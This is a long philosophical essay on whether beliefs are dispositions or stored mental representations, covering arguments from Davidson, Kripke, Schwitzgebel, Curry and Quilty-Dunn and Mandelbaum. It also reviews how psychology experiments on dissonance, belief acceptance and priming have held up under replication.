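Jaegwon Kim objected that such a property has no causal power of its own and only gives us information about the processes that do. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what makes a property causally relevant. Proposed tests include whether the effect depends on the property and whether a law connects the two. McKitrick (2005) concludes in *Are dispositions causally relevant?* that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts.

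Inference is harder for a dispositionalist to explain. When Ann concludes that the beer is warm, two of her beliefs seem to combine to cause a third. A dispositionalist can say that seeing the plug on the floor caused her to draw the conclusion, and that her readiness to draw it is part of believing that the beer is warm if the fridge is unplugged. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why she infers Q from P and "if P, then Q" for almost any P and Q she can think about. Fodor's mechanism, which matches sentences by their form, does explain it. The dispositionalist's best course is probably to accept that people have some such mechanism but deny that believing consists in having it.

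### Do people think of beliefs as inner causes?

The first step of the argument was that beliefs cause behaviour. Many philosophers and psychologists think this is part of the ordinary idea of belief, and often cite Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in support. In *Beliefs as inner causes*, Curry (2018) argues that they have no good evidence for this claim about the ordinary idea, and lists Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum among the philosophers who rely on intuition for it.

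The argument relies on a distinction Ned Hall drew in 2004 between two kinds of causation. One event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. One event produces another if it brings the other about, as a stone does when it breaks a glass. Curry gives the example of a niece who confesses a wrongdoing to her mother because she believes her mother loves her unconditionally. Everyone can agree that she wouldn't have confessed without this belief, but people who explain her confession this way need not think of the belief as a working part of her mind that produced the confession. They may mean that confessing fits a wider pattern, in which she also feels safe with her mother and tells her about everything important.

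Most children can say by about age four that another person has a false belief, and those who can also tend to be better at reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. Curry points out that this links belief with dependence at least as closely as with production. In Tania Lombrozo's experiments, people explaining deliberate actions judged causes by dependence alone. When an outcome depended on two people who had both acted intentionally, participants rated them as causes to a very similar degree, though only one was physically connected to the outcome. When people explained accidents, production mattered as well.

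Lombrozo's finding supports Curry's view only indirectly, because it concerns how people connect an agent with an outcome, not how they connect a belief with an action. But Curry's main claim is more modest: he could find no experiment that tested whether people think of beliefs as producing causes, and the researchers who assumed that they do were citing Davidson.

Davidson's own argument was that people often have several reasons for an action and act on only one of them. He thought that this reason must be, or point to, the cause that produced the action, since nothing else would distinguish it from the others. (He did not think that the belief itself was the cause. He held that beliefs are dispositions, and that the cause is an event such as noticing or remembering something.)

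Curry replies with the example of Patrick, who goes to the fridge for a bottled meal replacement that he believes is both filling and delicious. If he is hungry, we say he went because he believes it is filling. Curry thinks we can say this without supposing that only one of the two beliefs caused his movements. Going to the fridge out of hunger and going out of gluttony are different actions, even if they look the same, and each shows a different disposition.

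This may work for Patrick, but it is less convincing for Alice, who went to her office to see her assistant but could equally have gone to send e-mail. Describing her action as "going to see her assistant" already includes her reason. Curry still has to explain why that description is the right one, and Davidson would say it is right because of what caused her to go.

Even if Curry is right about how ordinary people think, behaviour could still have inner causes. Curry says so, and allows that Fodor may be right that the only fruitful way to study the mind is to model those causes on everyday beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can therefore answer that they are interested in what psychologists have found, not in what ordinary people assume. But then they can't simply assume that the states psychologists discover are the ones people talk about when they say what somebody believes.

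### London and Londres

In an example that Saul Kripke published in 1979, Pierre grows up in France speaking only French and concludes from what he hears that Londres is pretty. Later he moves to an unattractive part of London, learns English from his neighbours and concludes that London is ugly. He doesn't realise that Londres and London are the same city. He will say yes if a cousin in Paris asks whether Londres is worth a visit, and no if a neighbour asks the same about London. Philosophers call belief opaque because, as in this case, someone can believe something about a thing under one name but not under another.

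Representationalists explain Pierre's beliefs by saying that he has two mental words, LONDRES and LONDON, that refer to the same city. He has stored LONDRES IS PRETTY and LONDON IS UGLY. Because the two words differ in form, he doesn't notice a conflict, so he can be perfectly logical and still believe both.

Schwitzgebel treats Pierre as an in-between case, like the case in which Joe doesn't think Budweiser is a kind of beer. Pierre has some central dispositions of someone who believes London is ugly, since he sincerely says so in English. But he will deny it in French, because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

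Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this takes opacity for granted. They think a theory of belief should explain why Pierre's dispositions differ when he hears the two names, and that the reason is the difference between his two representations. Schwitzgebel can reply, as he does elsewhere, that he is describing what Pierre believes and leaving the causes to psychology. This is a fair division of labour, but "in between" doesn't seem to describe Pierre well, because, unlike Geraldine, he has a settled opinion about each of the two places he thinks he knows.

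A dispositionalist could instead say that Pierre has two beliefs, each with its own stereotype, because believing that London is ugly differs from believing that Londres is ugly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think similar problems would still arise, and cite an older puzzle about synonyms. A man who knows that "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days" mean the same thing may still wonder whether everyone who believes that a strike will last a fortnight also believes that it will last a period of fourteen days. He could hardly wonder whether everyone who believes that it will last a fortnight believes that it will last a fortnight. To handle this, a dispositionalist would need a separate stereotype for each form of words, and stereotypes that follow the wording so closely begin to look like descriptions of stored sentences.

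Nobody has observed the form of a mental word, so the representationalist's main reason for saying that Pierre has two words for the city is that he thinks and acts as if he did. Unless psychologists can find other evidence of the two words, or use them to predict something new, this explanation only redescribes how he thinks and acts.

### How a disposition could be true or false

Joe believes that there is beer in the fridge, but his flatmate has drunk it, so his belief is false. It makes no sense to call the solubility of salt false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum infer that dispositionalists have trouble explaining how beliefs can be true or false. Representationalists can explain this easily, because sentences can be true or false, and so can mental representations built like sentences.

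"Joe's belief" can mean either what he believes or his believing it. What he believes is a proposition, which in this case is false. His believing it is a state, and a dispositionalist can say that this state is false only in the sense that it is associated with a false proposition. The dispositionalist must then explain why this pattern of dispositions is associated with that proposition and not another. Stalnaker's definition suggests that it is because Joe is disposed to act in ways that would get him what he wants if there were beer in the fridge.

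Curry gives a similar answer that includes thoughts and feelings. The niece's dispositions to confide in her mother and to feel safe with her belong together because they make sense for someone who takes her mother to love her unconditionally. She lives as if this were true, and her mind doesn't need a separate part that represents it. Curry also cites Robert Matthews, who compares reporting a belief to taking a measurement. When we say that soup is at seventy degrees, the number describes how hot the soup is, but the soup doesn't contain the number. Similarly, we can use a proposition to describe Joe's state without supposing that he has a copy of it inside him.

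Curry admits that this account is only a sketch, and adds that nobody has a satisfactory account of how anything in nature comes to represent anything else. Fodor's theory has the same difficulty, since it does not explain why the mental symbol BEER means beer. The argument from truth therefore supports representationalism less strongly than the argument from opacity does.

The dispositionalist's harder task is to say which dispositions belong to which belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that Schwitzgebel treats assertion as central to some stereotypes and not to others without saying why. He can appeal to what ordinary people associate with each belief, but that makes belief depend on how people interpret one another. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, accepts this consequence. He argues that dispositionalists have no principled way of telling one belief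 from another unless they combine their view with interpretivism. Otherwise their theory will turn into psychofunctionalism or some other deep account.

### Hopes, sentences and parts

The metaphor of the belief box was meant to explain why Joe can also doubt or hope for anything he can believe. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant that dispositionalism is consistent with this fact, but say it can't explain it. They make the same complaint about a parallel between language and belief, which Fodor discussed in 1978 and credited to Zeno Vendler. People seem able to believe anything they can say, and vice versa. We should expect this if beliefs are built like sentences.

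The parallel with language may have a less interesting explanation. We identify a belief by putting a sentence after "believes that", so every belief we can mention must be one we can express. Saying P sincerely is also one of the dispositions in the stereotype for believing P, so anyone who can do this already has part of the pattern. Neither point explains why people who can believe something can also hope for it. A dispositionalist might say that both attitudes use the same abilities, such as the ability to think about beer and fridges.

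Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would then ask how these abilities combine. Systematicity suggests that thoughts have parts, and they ask what the parts of a disposition could be. A tendency to go to the fridge contains nothing that stands for beer. The dispositionalist has to answer that the parts belong to whatever gives Joe his dispositions. Once again, he lets the representationalist explain the facts but denies that the explanation is an account of what belief is.

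### Is belief like solubility or like water?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that dispositionalists can't keep giving this answer. They allow that a dispositionalist may accept representations in low-level processes that are not themselves beliefs. But they argue that if representations explain the central facts about belief, such as its role in inference, they must be part of what belief is. They hold that, at least for things that natural science studies, we should accept whatever account of their nature our successful explanations rely on. Since the best explanations of belief rely on representations, they conclude that beliefs are relations to representations.

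Salt dissolves because it is a crystal of charged particles, which water molecules pull apart and surround. Sugar molecules are not charged, but water molecules form weak bonds with them and draw them out of the crystal intact. Molecular structure explains everything important about the solubility of both substances, including how much of each will dissolve at a given temperature. But solubility is not itself a molecular structure, because salt and sugar have different structures and both are soluble.

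So even if representations explain belief, it doesn't follow that beliefs are representations. A dispositionalist can say that representations explain why human beings have the dispositions that make them believers, just as the structure of salt explains why it is soluble. Another creature might have the same dispositions for a different reason, as Alpha-1 was meant to, and on this view it would have beliefs too.

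In other cases, scientists did find out what something is by explaining how it behaves. Chemists used water's composition to explain why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt, and concluded that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. Most philosophers would now say that the twater on Putnam's Twin Earth is not water. If belief is like water in this respect, Alpha-1 has only something that resembles belief.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's general principle doesn't tell us whether belief is more like solubility or water, because scientists have successfully explained both. We call anything that dissolves "soluble", whatever the mechanism, but we use "water" for a particular substance. So the question is whether "belief" is a word for what people are disposed to do, think and feel, or for a kind of state that psychologists can discover. If it is a word for dispositions, belief might not be something whose nature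 science has to reveal, and the principle would not apply.

Schwitzgebel doubts that any account of belief is the true one regardless of our purposes. In the conclusion of his 2002 paper, he compares asking which account is really true to asking whether the ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game. He offers his account as a supplement to representational accounts, which he thinks will sometimes be more useful in cognitive science. He accepts that the two will sometimes disagree about what a person believes, so they can't both be true without exception. But he thinks we can use both as models, as scientists often do with theories that are not strictly true.

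This makes his view hard to refute, but also less of a rival to representationalism than the claim that belief is nothing more than a pattern of dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would find the compromise too generous. If psychologists discover laws about how beliefs form, persist and change that nobody could have predicted from the everyday stereotypes, they will have a reason to treat belief as chemists treat water. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think psychologists have already discovered several such laws, mostly in social psychology, a field they say earlier psychofunctionalists overlooked.

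## The experiments used against dispositionalism and how they have held up

Schwitzgebel complained in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* that psychofunctionalists had offered only promises and cartoon sketches of the mind. In reply, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum proposed several laws of belief. According to these laws, people acquire beliefs automatically, before judging whether they are true. Evidence against a belief makes people uncomfortable, and they change their minds in whatever way most easily relieves the discomfort. A belief grows stronger if they leave it alone, and stronger still if they keep thinking about it. The more often they use it, the more easily it comes to mind.

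Some of these laws needn't worry a dispositionalist. Everyone knows that people dislike hearing they are wrong, so a disposition to feel uncomfortable when contradicted could belong to the stereotype for almost any belief. A law threatens dispositionalism more if nobody would have guessed it from everyday experience, or if it depends on how the mind stores what a person believes. Many of the experiments also come from social psychology, where well-known results have often failed to replicate.

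### Sorting cards

Suppose Ann has to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards, and Ben has to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Both should end up with the same 26 cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that people with Ben's instructions are much slower and make more mistakes. They cite *A Study of Thinking* (1956) by Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think Ben sorts slowly and badly because he and Ann represent the task differently. When Ann sees a spade, she classifies it as a spade, which matches her instructions. Ben probably classifies it as a spade too, but he then has to translate SPADE into NON-DIAMOND AND NON-HEART. A dispositionalist could say that Ben's belief about the task just is a disposition to sort slowly and badly, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where that disposition comes from.

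Psychologists have often confirmed that negatives take longer to process. In 1972, Herbert Clark and William Chase asked people to check sentences such as "the star isn't above the plus" against a picture, and the negative added more than half a second. Ben's instructions are also ambiguous, since a heart is a non-diamond, so he may lose some time working out what the experimenter wants.

After a few cards, Ben may notice that he only needs to pick out the black ones. He will then sort as fast as Ann, although he still believes his task is to collect the non-diamonds and non-hearts. His speed therefore seems to depend on how he is thinking about the cards at the time rather than on his standing belief about the task. A dispositionalist can accept that the form of a representation affects how quickly people think, since this doesn't settle what a standing belief is.

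### One dollar or twenty

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel an unpleasant tension, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their beliefs conflict, and that they try to get rid of it. To test the theory, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, recruited 71 male students at Stanford. Each spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, and another half-hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time.

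The experimenter then told some of the students that his usual assistant couldn't come. He offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, a woman who was secretly working for him, that the tasks were great fun. Afterwards an interviewer who didn't know which group a student was in asked him what he really thought of the tasks. Festinger and Carlsmith left out eleven students, including five who had become suspicious, and analysed the answers of the remaining sixty: twenty who were offered $1, twenty who were offered $20 and twenty who received no offer.

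| Group | How enjoyable were the tasks? (−5 to +5) | Would you take part in a similar experiment? (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked to say anything | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Paid $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Paid $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

Festinger and Carlsmith had predicted that the students with the smaller reward would like the tasks more. They thought dissonance depended on the fraction D/(D + C), where D stands for the considerations that conflict with what the student said and C for those that support it. Suppose D is 4. If $1 adds 1 to C, the fraction is 0.8, and if $20 adds 12, it is 0.25. A student with $20 knows why he lied, so he has little dissonance to reduce. A student with $1 has more, and he can reduce it by deciding that the tasks were fun after all.

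Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think dissonance usually arises when something conflicts with a person's belief that he is good, clever or consistent. On their account, the student paid $1 believes he lied for no good reason, which suggests that he is a bad person. This conflicts with his belief that he is good, so he unconsciously changes his belief about the tasks and no longer has to think of himself as a liar. They argue that this process requires beliefs to be inner states that act on one another.

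They also exaggerate the result. They write that all the students detested the tasks before lying, and that those paid $20 still thought the tasks were terrible afterwards. But Festinger and Carlsmith didn't ask for ratings before the lie, and the students who told no lie rated the tasks just below neutral.

In the 1960s Daryl Bem, who worked in B. F. Skinner's behaviourist tradition, offered an explanation that suits a dispositionalist better. He suggested that people often infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would. On this account, a student notices that he called the tasks fun for only a dollar and concludes that he must have enjoyed them. When Bem described the experiment to other people and asked them to guess the students' ratings, their guesses followed the same pattern. His explanation still involves an inference, but it doesn't require a painful clash between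 stored beliefs.

### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt instead of how much they were paid. They typically asked students to write an essay supporting something they opposed, telling some that they could refuse and simply instructing the others to write. Having no choice is an outside reason for writing the essay, much as the $20 was for lying, so the students who were told they could refuse should change their opinions more.

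*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Its design followed a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, who had found a very large effect with ten people in each group. In most laboratories, students wrote in favour of raising tuition fees. A third group, who could also refuse, suggested other policies for a committee to consider, which gave them no reason to feel inconsistent.

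The students who heard that they could refuse felt freer, rating their freedom to decline at 6.50 on a nine-point scale, against 4.44 for those told to write. But the two groups' opinions about fees were almost the same. On another nine-point scale, where 9 meant strong support for the increase, the averages were 2.60 with a choice and 2.66 without one. The students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14. Choice made a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, and writing in favour of higher fees instead of on a neutral topic made a difference of 0.26.

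Writing the essay therefore changed people's opinions slightly, whether or not they had a choice. Vaidis and colleagues note that this could be an effect of inconsistency, as Festinger's original theory implies. It could also be that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. (Festinger and Carlsmith had considered a similar explanation of their own result. They recorded what the students said to the woman, and found that those with $1 did not argue more convincingly than those with $20.)

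Students who argued for higher fees also felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote on a neutral topic, which is hard to explain on Bem's account. But the ones who felt most conflicted ended up supporting the increase least. If people change their minds to escape discomfort, one might expect the reverse. That second finding isn't decisive, because students who strongly opposed higher fees probably found the essay harder to write and were also less likely to change their minds.

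Some critics argued that the students without a choice still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings of freedom in groups without a choice, and that researchers had interpreted those studies as supporting the theory. They also listed about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, of which only four averaged more than 35 people per group and none had registered its plans in advance.

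The replication team agree that they haven't refuted dissonance theory, and they did not repeat the study with $1 and $20. But the result is a particular problem for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. If dissonance comes from a threat to people's belief that they are good or consistent, it should matter a great deal whether they could have refused. The replication supports Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's claim that acting against one's opinions is unpleasant, but not the more surprising claim that people then change their beliefs to relieve the feeling.

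### Albums and art prints

Researchers have also looked for dissonance in people who choose between two things they like about equally. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women students to rate household goods, such as a toaster and a coffee maker, then let each of them choose one of two to keep. When they rated the goods again, they tended to raise their rating of the one they had chosen and lower their rating of the one they had rejected. Brehm attributed this to dissonance about the good points of what they gave up and the bad points of what they took.

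Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that this change occurs only in people who don't remember their original rankings, and that it is considerably larger in people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new conscious memories. They cite a 2001 study by Matthew Lieberman and colleagues, who asked amnesic patients and healthy people to rank art prints, choose between pairs of them and rank them again. The patients couldn't remember what they had chosen, but they changed their rankings at least as much as the healthy participants did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the reasoning behind the change is unconscious.

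In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the rankings could move in this way even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man has always liked album A slightly more than album B, but his rankings vary a little from day to day. Today he puts B sixth and A seventh. When he has to choose between them, he will probably take A, because he likes it more. When he ranks the albums again, he will probably put A above B. The experimenter will see the chosen album rise and the rejected one fall, and may conclude that the choice caused the change.

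Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rank a set of prints twice and then choose between them. The prints they later chose had already risen in the second ranking, before they had a choice to justify. Experiments before 2010 generally lacked this control, including the one with amnesic patients. The statistical effect doesn't depend on remembering the choice, so the patients' results may not be evidence of unconscious reasoning. If the patients ranked less consistently than other people, the effect could even have been larger in them.

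Some real effect seems to remain. In 2021, Hadas Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 studies that had controlled for Chen and Risen's problem, and found that choosing changed preferences by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. But the effect may depend on memory after all. Moti Salti and colleagues reported in 2014 that the change was strongly related to whether people remembered their choices. This counts against the conclusion Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum drew from the amnesic patients, though it doesn't strictly contradict them, since they were writing about memory for the original rankings.

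A dispositionalist can accept that choosing changes preferences. This isn't very surprising, since Aesop's fable already describes a fox who decides that grapes are sour once he can't have them. Liking an album also isn't obviously a belief. Social psychologists use the word "attitude" for likes and dislikes as well as for opinions, so a law about attitudes in their sense may not be a law about belief.

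### The flood that did not come

Another proposed law is that strong evidence against a cherished belief can make the believer hold it more firmly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin believed that aliens had warned her of a flood on 21 December 1954 and would send flying saucers to rescue her followers. The psychologists joined the group undercover. They reported that when neither the saucers nor the flood arrived, members who had previously avoided publicity became eager to spread their message.

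In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew this. In April and May 1954, Martin was already recording messages that told her to spread the news. Her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, sent announcements to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine printed two of his letters that autumn. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot. Festinger and his co-authors treated the salesman's visit as unimportant, but they presented a similar conversation on 18 December as an example of vigorous recruiting.

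Some of the recruiting that Kelly describes took place on 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had already failed to appear when expected. Festinger's defenders could say that this recruiting followed a disappointment, but they can't say the same of the messages and letters from earlier in the year.

The psychologists also influenced what they were observing. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he encouraged this. On the night the prophecy failed, he criticised her first explanation and left the house, telling Laughead that he was losing his faith. When he returned and announced that his doubts were gone, Martin cheered up and wrote a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to Kelly, she later recanted and the group soon broke up. Martin went on receiving messages from other beings for decades, under the name Sister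 Thedra, so she seems to have kept the outlook behind the prophecy after giving up the prophecy itself.

Kelly adds that researchers who studied other groups generally didn't find what Festinger had described. For example, failed predictions reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses. Experiments on ordinary political beliefs had similar results. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter corrected false claims on 52 topics for more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none of the corrections made people believe the false claim more firmly. There is better evidence for the milder law that people prefer information that agrees with them. A 2009 review by William Hart and colleagues found a moderate preference.

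Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also use dissonance to explain why Geraldine is so hard on her friend whose daughter takes drugs. The conversation activates both her belief that Adam smokes marijuana and her belief that he doesn't, and she relieves the discomfort by condemning someone else. This account is plausible, but Geraldine is an invented character, so it isn't further evidence for the law.

### Believing what one reads

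Daniel Gilbert preferred a view he found in Spinoza, that understanding a statement already involves believing it and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. He contrasted this with a view he associated with Descartes, that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. If Gilbert's preferred view is right, someone who is interrupted before rejecting a false statement should be left believing it.

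In an experiment that Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone published in 1990, people read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded, and the participants had to press a button. They later identified about 55 per cent of the false statements as false when there had been no tone, but only about 35 per cent when there had been one. After a tone, they also more often remembered false statements as true. The interruption did not make them remember true statements as false.

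Gilbert, Malone and Romin Tafarodi found a similar effect on people's decisions in 1993. Participants read crime reports in which red print marked the false statements, then recommended a prison sentence. Some read false statements that made the crime look worse, and others read ones that made it look less serious. Among participants who had to watch for certain digits while reading, the first group recommended about eleven years and the second about six. Without the digit task, the difference was only about a year.

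Mandelbaum made these experiments central to *Thinking Is Believing* (2014), in which he argued that people can't entertain a statement without believing it. He also cited evidence that people keep believing a claim after an experimenter tells them it is false. In a 1975 study, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes and received invented scores. After learning that the scores were invented, students given high scores still thought more highly of their own ability at the task than students given low scores did.

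This law would be the hardest for a dispositionalist to accept. Suppose someone reads "a monishna is a star", rejects it a second later and never thinks of it again. Mandelbaum would say she briefly believed it, but a dispositionalist would say she didn't, because she never had anything like the pattern of dispositions that goes with the belief.

But Gilbert's experiments don't settle the matter. He could detect a belief only through what participants did afterward, such as answering "true" or recommending a longer prison sentence. The statement had a lasting effect on those participants, so a dispositionalist can agree that they believed it to some extent. If a statement has no such effect, the experiments can't show that the reader believed it.

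The results may also have a simpler explanation. Learning that a monishna is not a star tells you almost nothing, so you may not bother to remember it. In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov found that interruptions did not have the effect Gilbert found when it was informative to learn that a statement was false.

Marion Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment in a preregistered study published in 2022, using both plausible and implausible statements. If people accept everything before evaluating it, plausibility should make no difference at that first stage. But the bias towards "true" did not occur for implausible statements, which people who were interrupted tended to treat as false. This suggests that readers take account of plausibility from the start, though they may still quickly accept whatever seems likely enough.

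### Beliefs that grow stronger unaided

A person may reject a claim because she distrusts the newspaper that printed it, but find it more convincing a few weeks later. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, and their usual explanation is that people forget the source, or stop connecting it with the claim, before they forget the claim. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say it is unclear how a disposition could grow stronger without being exercised.

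The effect is difficult to produce. Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald failed to find it in seven attempts in the 1970s. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín pooled the research in 2004 and concluded that it does occur, but mainly when the message is persuasive and people learn only afterwards that the source is unreliable. Their conclusion is much narrower than a law that beliefs strengthen if left alone.

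A disposition can also grow stronger without being exercised. A log in a shed becomes easier to burn as it dries, even if nobody lights it. Similarly, if a woman was less ready to accept the story because she distrusted the newspaper, she will become more ready to accept it as she forgets where she read it.

There is more support for the claim that repetition strengthens belief. Many experiments show that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also say that thinking "I'm a good person!" makes people believe it more strongly, but this doesn't seem to work for everyone. In 2009, Joanne Wood and colleagues found that people with low self-esteem felt worse after repeating "I'm a lovable person".

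### Nurses, doctors and a hidden number

Semantic priming is the most reliable effect that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss. In 1971, David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed people two strings of letters and asked whether both were words. People answered about 85 milliseconds faster when the words were related, like "nurse" and "doctor", than when they were not. Psychologists have reproduced this effect many times. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't rely on the separate, more famous claim that reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly, which Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to replicate in 2012.

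They suggest that reading "doctor" activates the concept DOCTOR, and that the activation spreads to related concepts such as NURSE. If the same concepts combine to form thoughts, this would also explain why thoughts have parts. But priming shows only that some words make others easier to recognise. It doesn't show how concepts combine, and a connection between two concepts isn't a belief. Michael Masson showed in 1995 that a network can produce priming without a separate unit for each word, if related words have overlapping patterns of activity.

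A 2012 experiment by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues comes closest to showing a mechanism like Fodor's. Participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The researchers then flashed a 3 on the screen, too briefly for most people to notice, and asked whether another number was odd or even. People answered faster when that number was 8, as if they had already inferred it. Flashing an 8 did not speed up their answers about 3. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that the mind draws such inferences automatically, by responding to the form of its representations.

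Reverberi and colleagues also tested another simple form of argument, from "there is a 3 or there is an 8" and "there is not a 3" to "there is an 8", but found no priming. If unconscious inference depends only on logical form, it is odd that one elementary rule should produce priming and the other not. Perhaps only some rules are automatic. Or perhaps reading "if 3 then 8" leads people to expect an 8 after a 3, as the first notes of a tune lead them to expect the next ones. This would also explain why the effect ran in only one direction.

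The participants also had no reason to believe the sentences, which were only puzzles on a screen. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that people believe whatever they read, but then their argument would depend on Gilbert's theory. If the result is sound, it supports Fodor's view that people can draw inferences by form, but it would count against dispositionalism only if the states involved had to be beliefs.

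| Effect | Present standing | Would it tell against dispositionalism if sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative instructions slow down card sorting | Secure, as part of a general finding about negatives | Only slightly; it concerns how people think while sorting |
| People change their opinions more if they could have refused to argue against them | Not found in 39 laboratories; the study with $1 and $20 has had no test on this scale | Somewhat, if the change comes from an unconscious clash between beliefs |
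| Choosing something makes people like it more | Probably real, but smaller than early studies suggested | Hardly; it concerns preferences, and common sense half expects it |
| The same change occurs without memory of the choice | Doubtful, since the study of amnesic patients lacked the necessary control | Somewhat, as evidence of unconscious reasoning |
| Failed prophecies strengthen belief | Archival evidence contradicts the original case, and studies of other groups mostly disagree with it | Somewhat, since it would be surprising, though the evidence is all about behaviour |
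| People believe whatever they read before judging it | Disputed; it did not hold for implausible statements in 2022 | Yes, if people briefly believe things without acquiring the usual dispositions |
| A rejected claim becomes more convincing with time | Real under narrow conditions | No; dispositions can strengthen without being exercised |
| Related words prime each other | Secure | No; it concerns words and concepts |
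| People draw "if–then" inferences from a number they did not notice | Suggestive, but other simple inferences showed no effect | Only if the states involved in the inference are beliefs |

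## The dispositionalist case against stored beliefs, 2018 to 2024

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum objected that dispositionalists leave the workings of the mind out of their theory of belief. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists put too much in, because their view commits them to detailed claims about how the mind stores information, and these claims look implausible when applied to a simple case. He began the paper in 2019, posted it online in 2023, and published it in 2026 in *The Nature of Belief*, a collection he edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong.

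### Four commitments

Schwitzgebel is criticising a strong version of the view, which he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism and associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. An excerpt from the chapter, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), defines it by four claims:

- Presence: in standard cases, someone who believes P has a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind.
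- Discreteness: apart from rare or brief exceptions, the representation is either there or not there. It can't be half-present.
- Kinematics: beliefs and desires cause rational actions by interacting, and they interact as they do because of what they are about, or because of some feature of the mental sentences that corresponds to what they are about. Beliefs produce other beliefs in the same way.
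- Specificity: a rational action or inference comes from retrieving a particular set of beliefs and desires, and not other beliefs and desires that closely resemble them.

Suppose Joe goes to the fridge for a beer. According to these claims, the whole sentence THERE IS BEER IN THE FRIDGE was in his memory. That sentence, rather than a similar one such as THERE IS SOMETHING TO DRINK IN THE FRIDGE, combined with his desire for a beer and caused him to go to the kitchen.

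Schwitzgebel first listed the four claims in a 2019 blog post, *industrial grade realism about beliefs*, and asked whether they were fair. Mandelbaum replied in the comments that they were, and that he thought Quilty-Dunn would agree. He would have adjusted Kinematics and Specificity, because he thinks rational actions can arise in many ways and beliefs may be able to drive action without desires. But he thought these points made no difference to the main dispute.

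### Why Cynthia got up

Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia going to the kitchen for a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge. She also believes that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles in the refrigerator door, and that there is cheap beer where her roommate usually puts it. If nine features of the situation, such as the brand, price, number and location of the beer, can each be specified in ten ways, there are 10<sup>9</sup>, or a billion, slightly different things that Cynthia could believe about the beer. She might agree to any of them without seeming to work anything out.

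If Cynthia has stored all these beliefs, Specificity implies that there is an exact answer to which ones she retrieved just before she stood up. She might have retrieved one, or 37, or 814,406. Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification, and he thinks most people will see that it isn't a real problem. Suppose someone explains that Cynthia got up because she believes there is beer in the fridge. It would be absurd to scan her brain and correct them by saying that she actually got up because she believes there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. He compares such a correction to insisting that exactly one sentence states the cause of the First World War.

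A representationalist could answer that the scan would add detail to the everyday explanation without contradicting it, since people who say "she believes there's beer in the fridge" don't usually mean to report the exact wording of a mental sentence. The representationalist could also deny that Cynthia stores a billion sentences. If she stores only three or four, asking which one she used is much less absurd. Schwitzgebel postpones this second reply until he discusses tacit belief, so the argument about Cynthia is only as strong as his case against storing a few sentences and deriving the rest.

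### One large map

Another possible reply is that Cynthia has a single complex representation, something like a map of the kitchen. It shows where the fridge is and where the beer is inside it. It is blurred where she is unsure, perhaps about the number of bottles, and it has labels such as "Lucky Lager". The billion sentences would then all be simplified descriptions of this map, and nobody would have to say which of them she retrieved.

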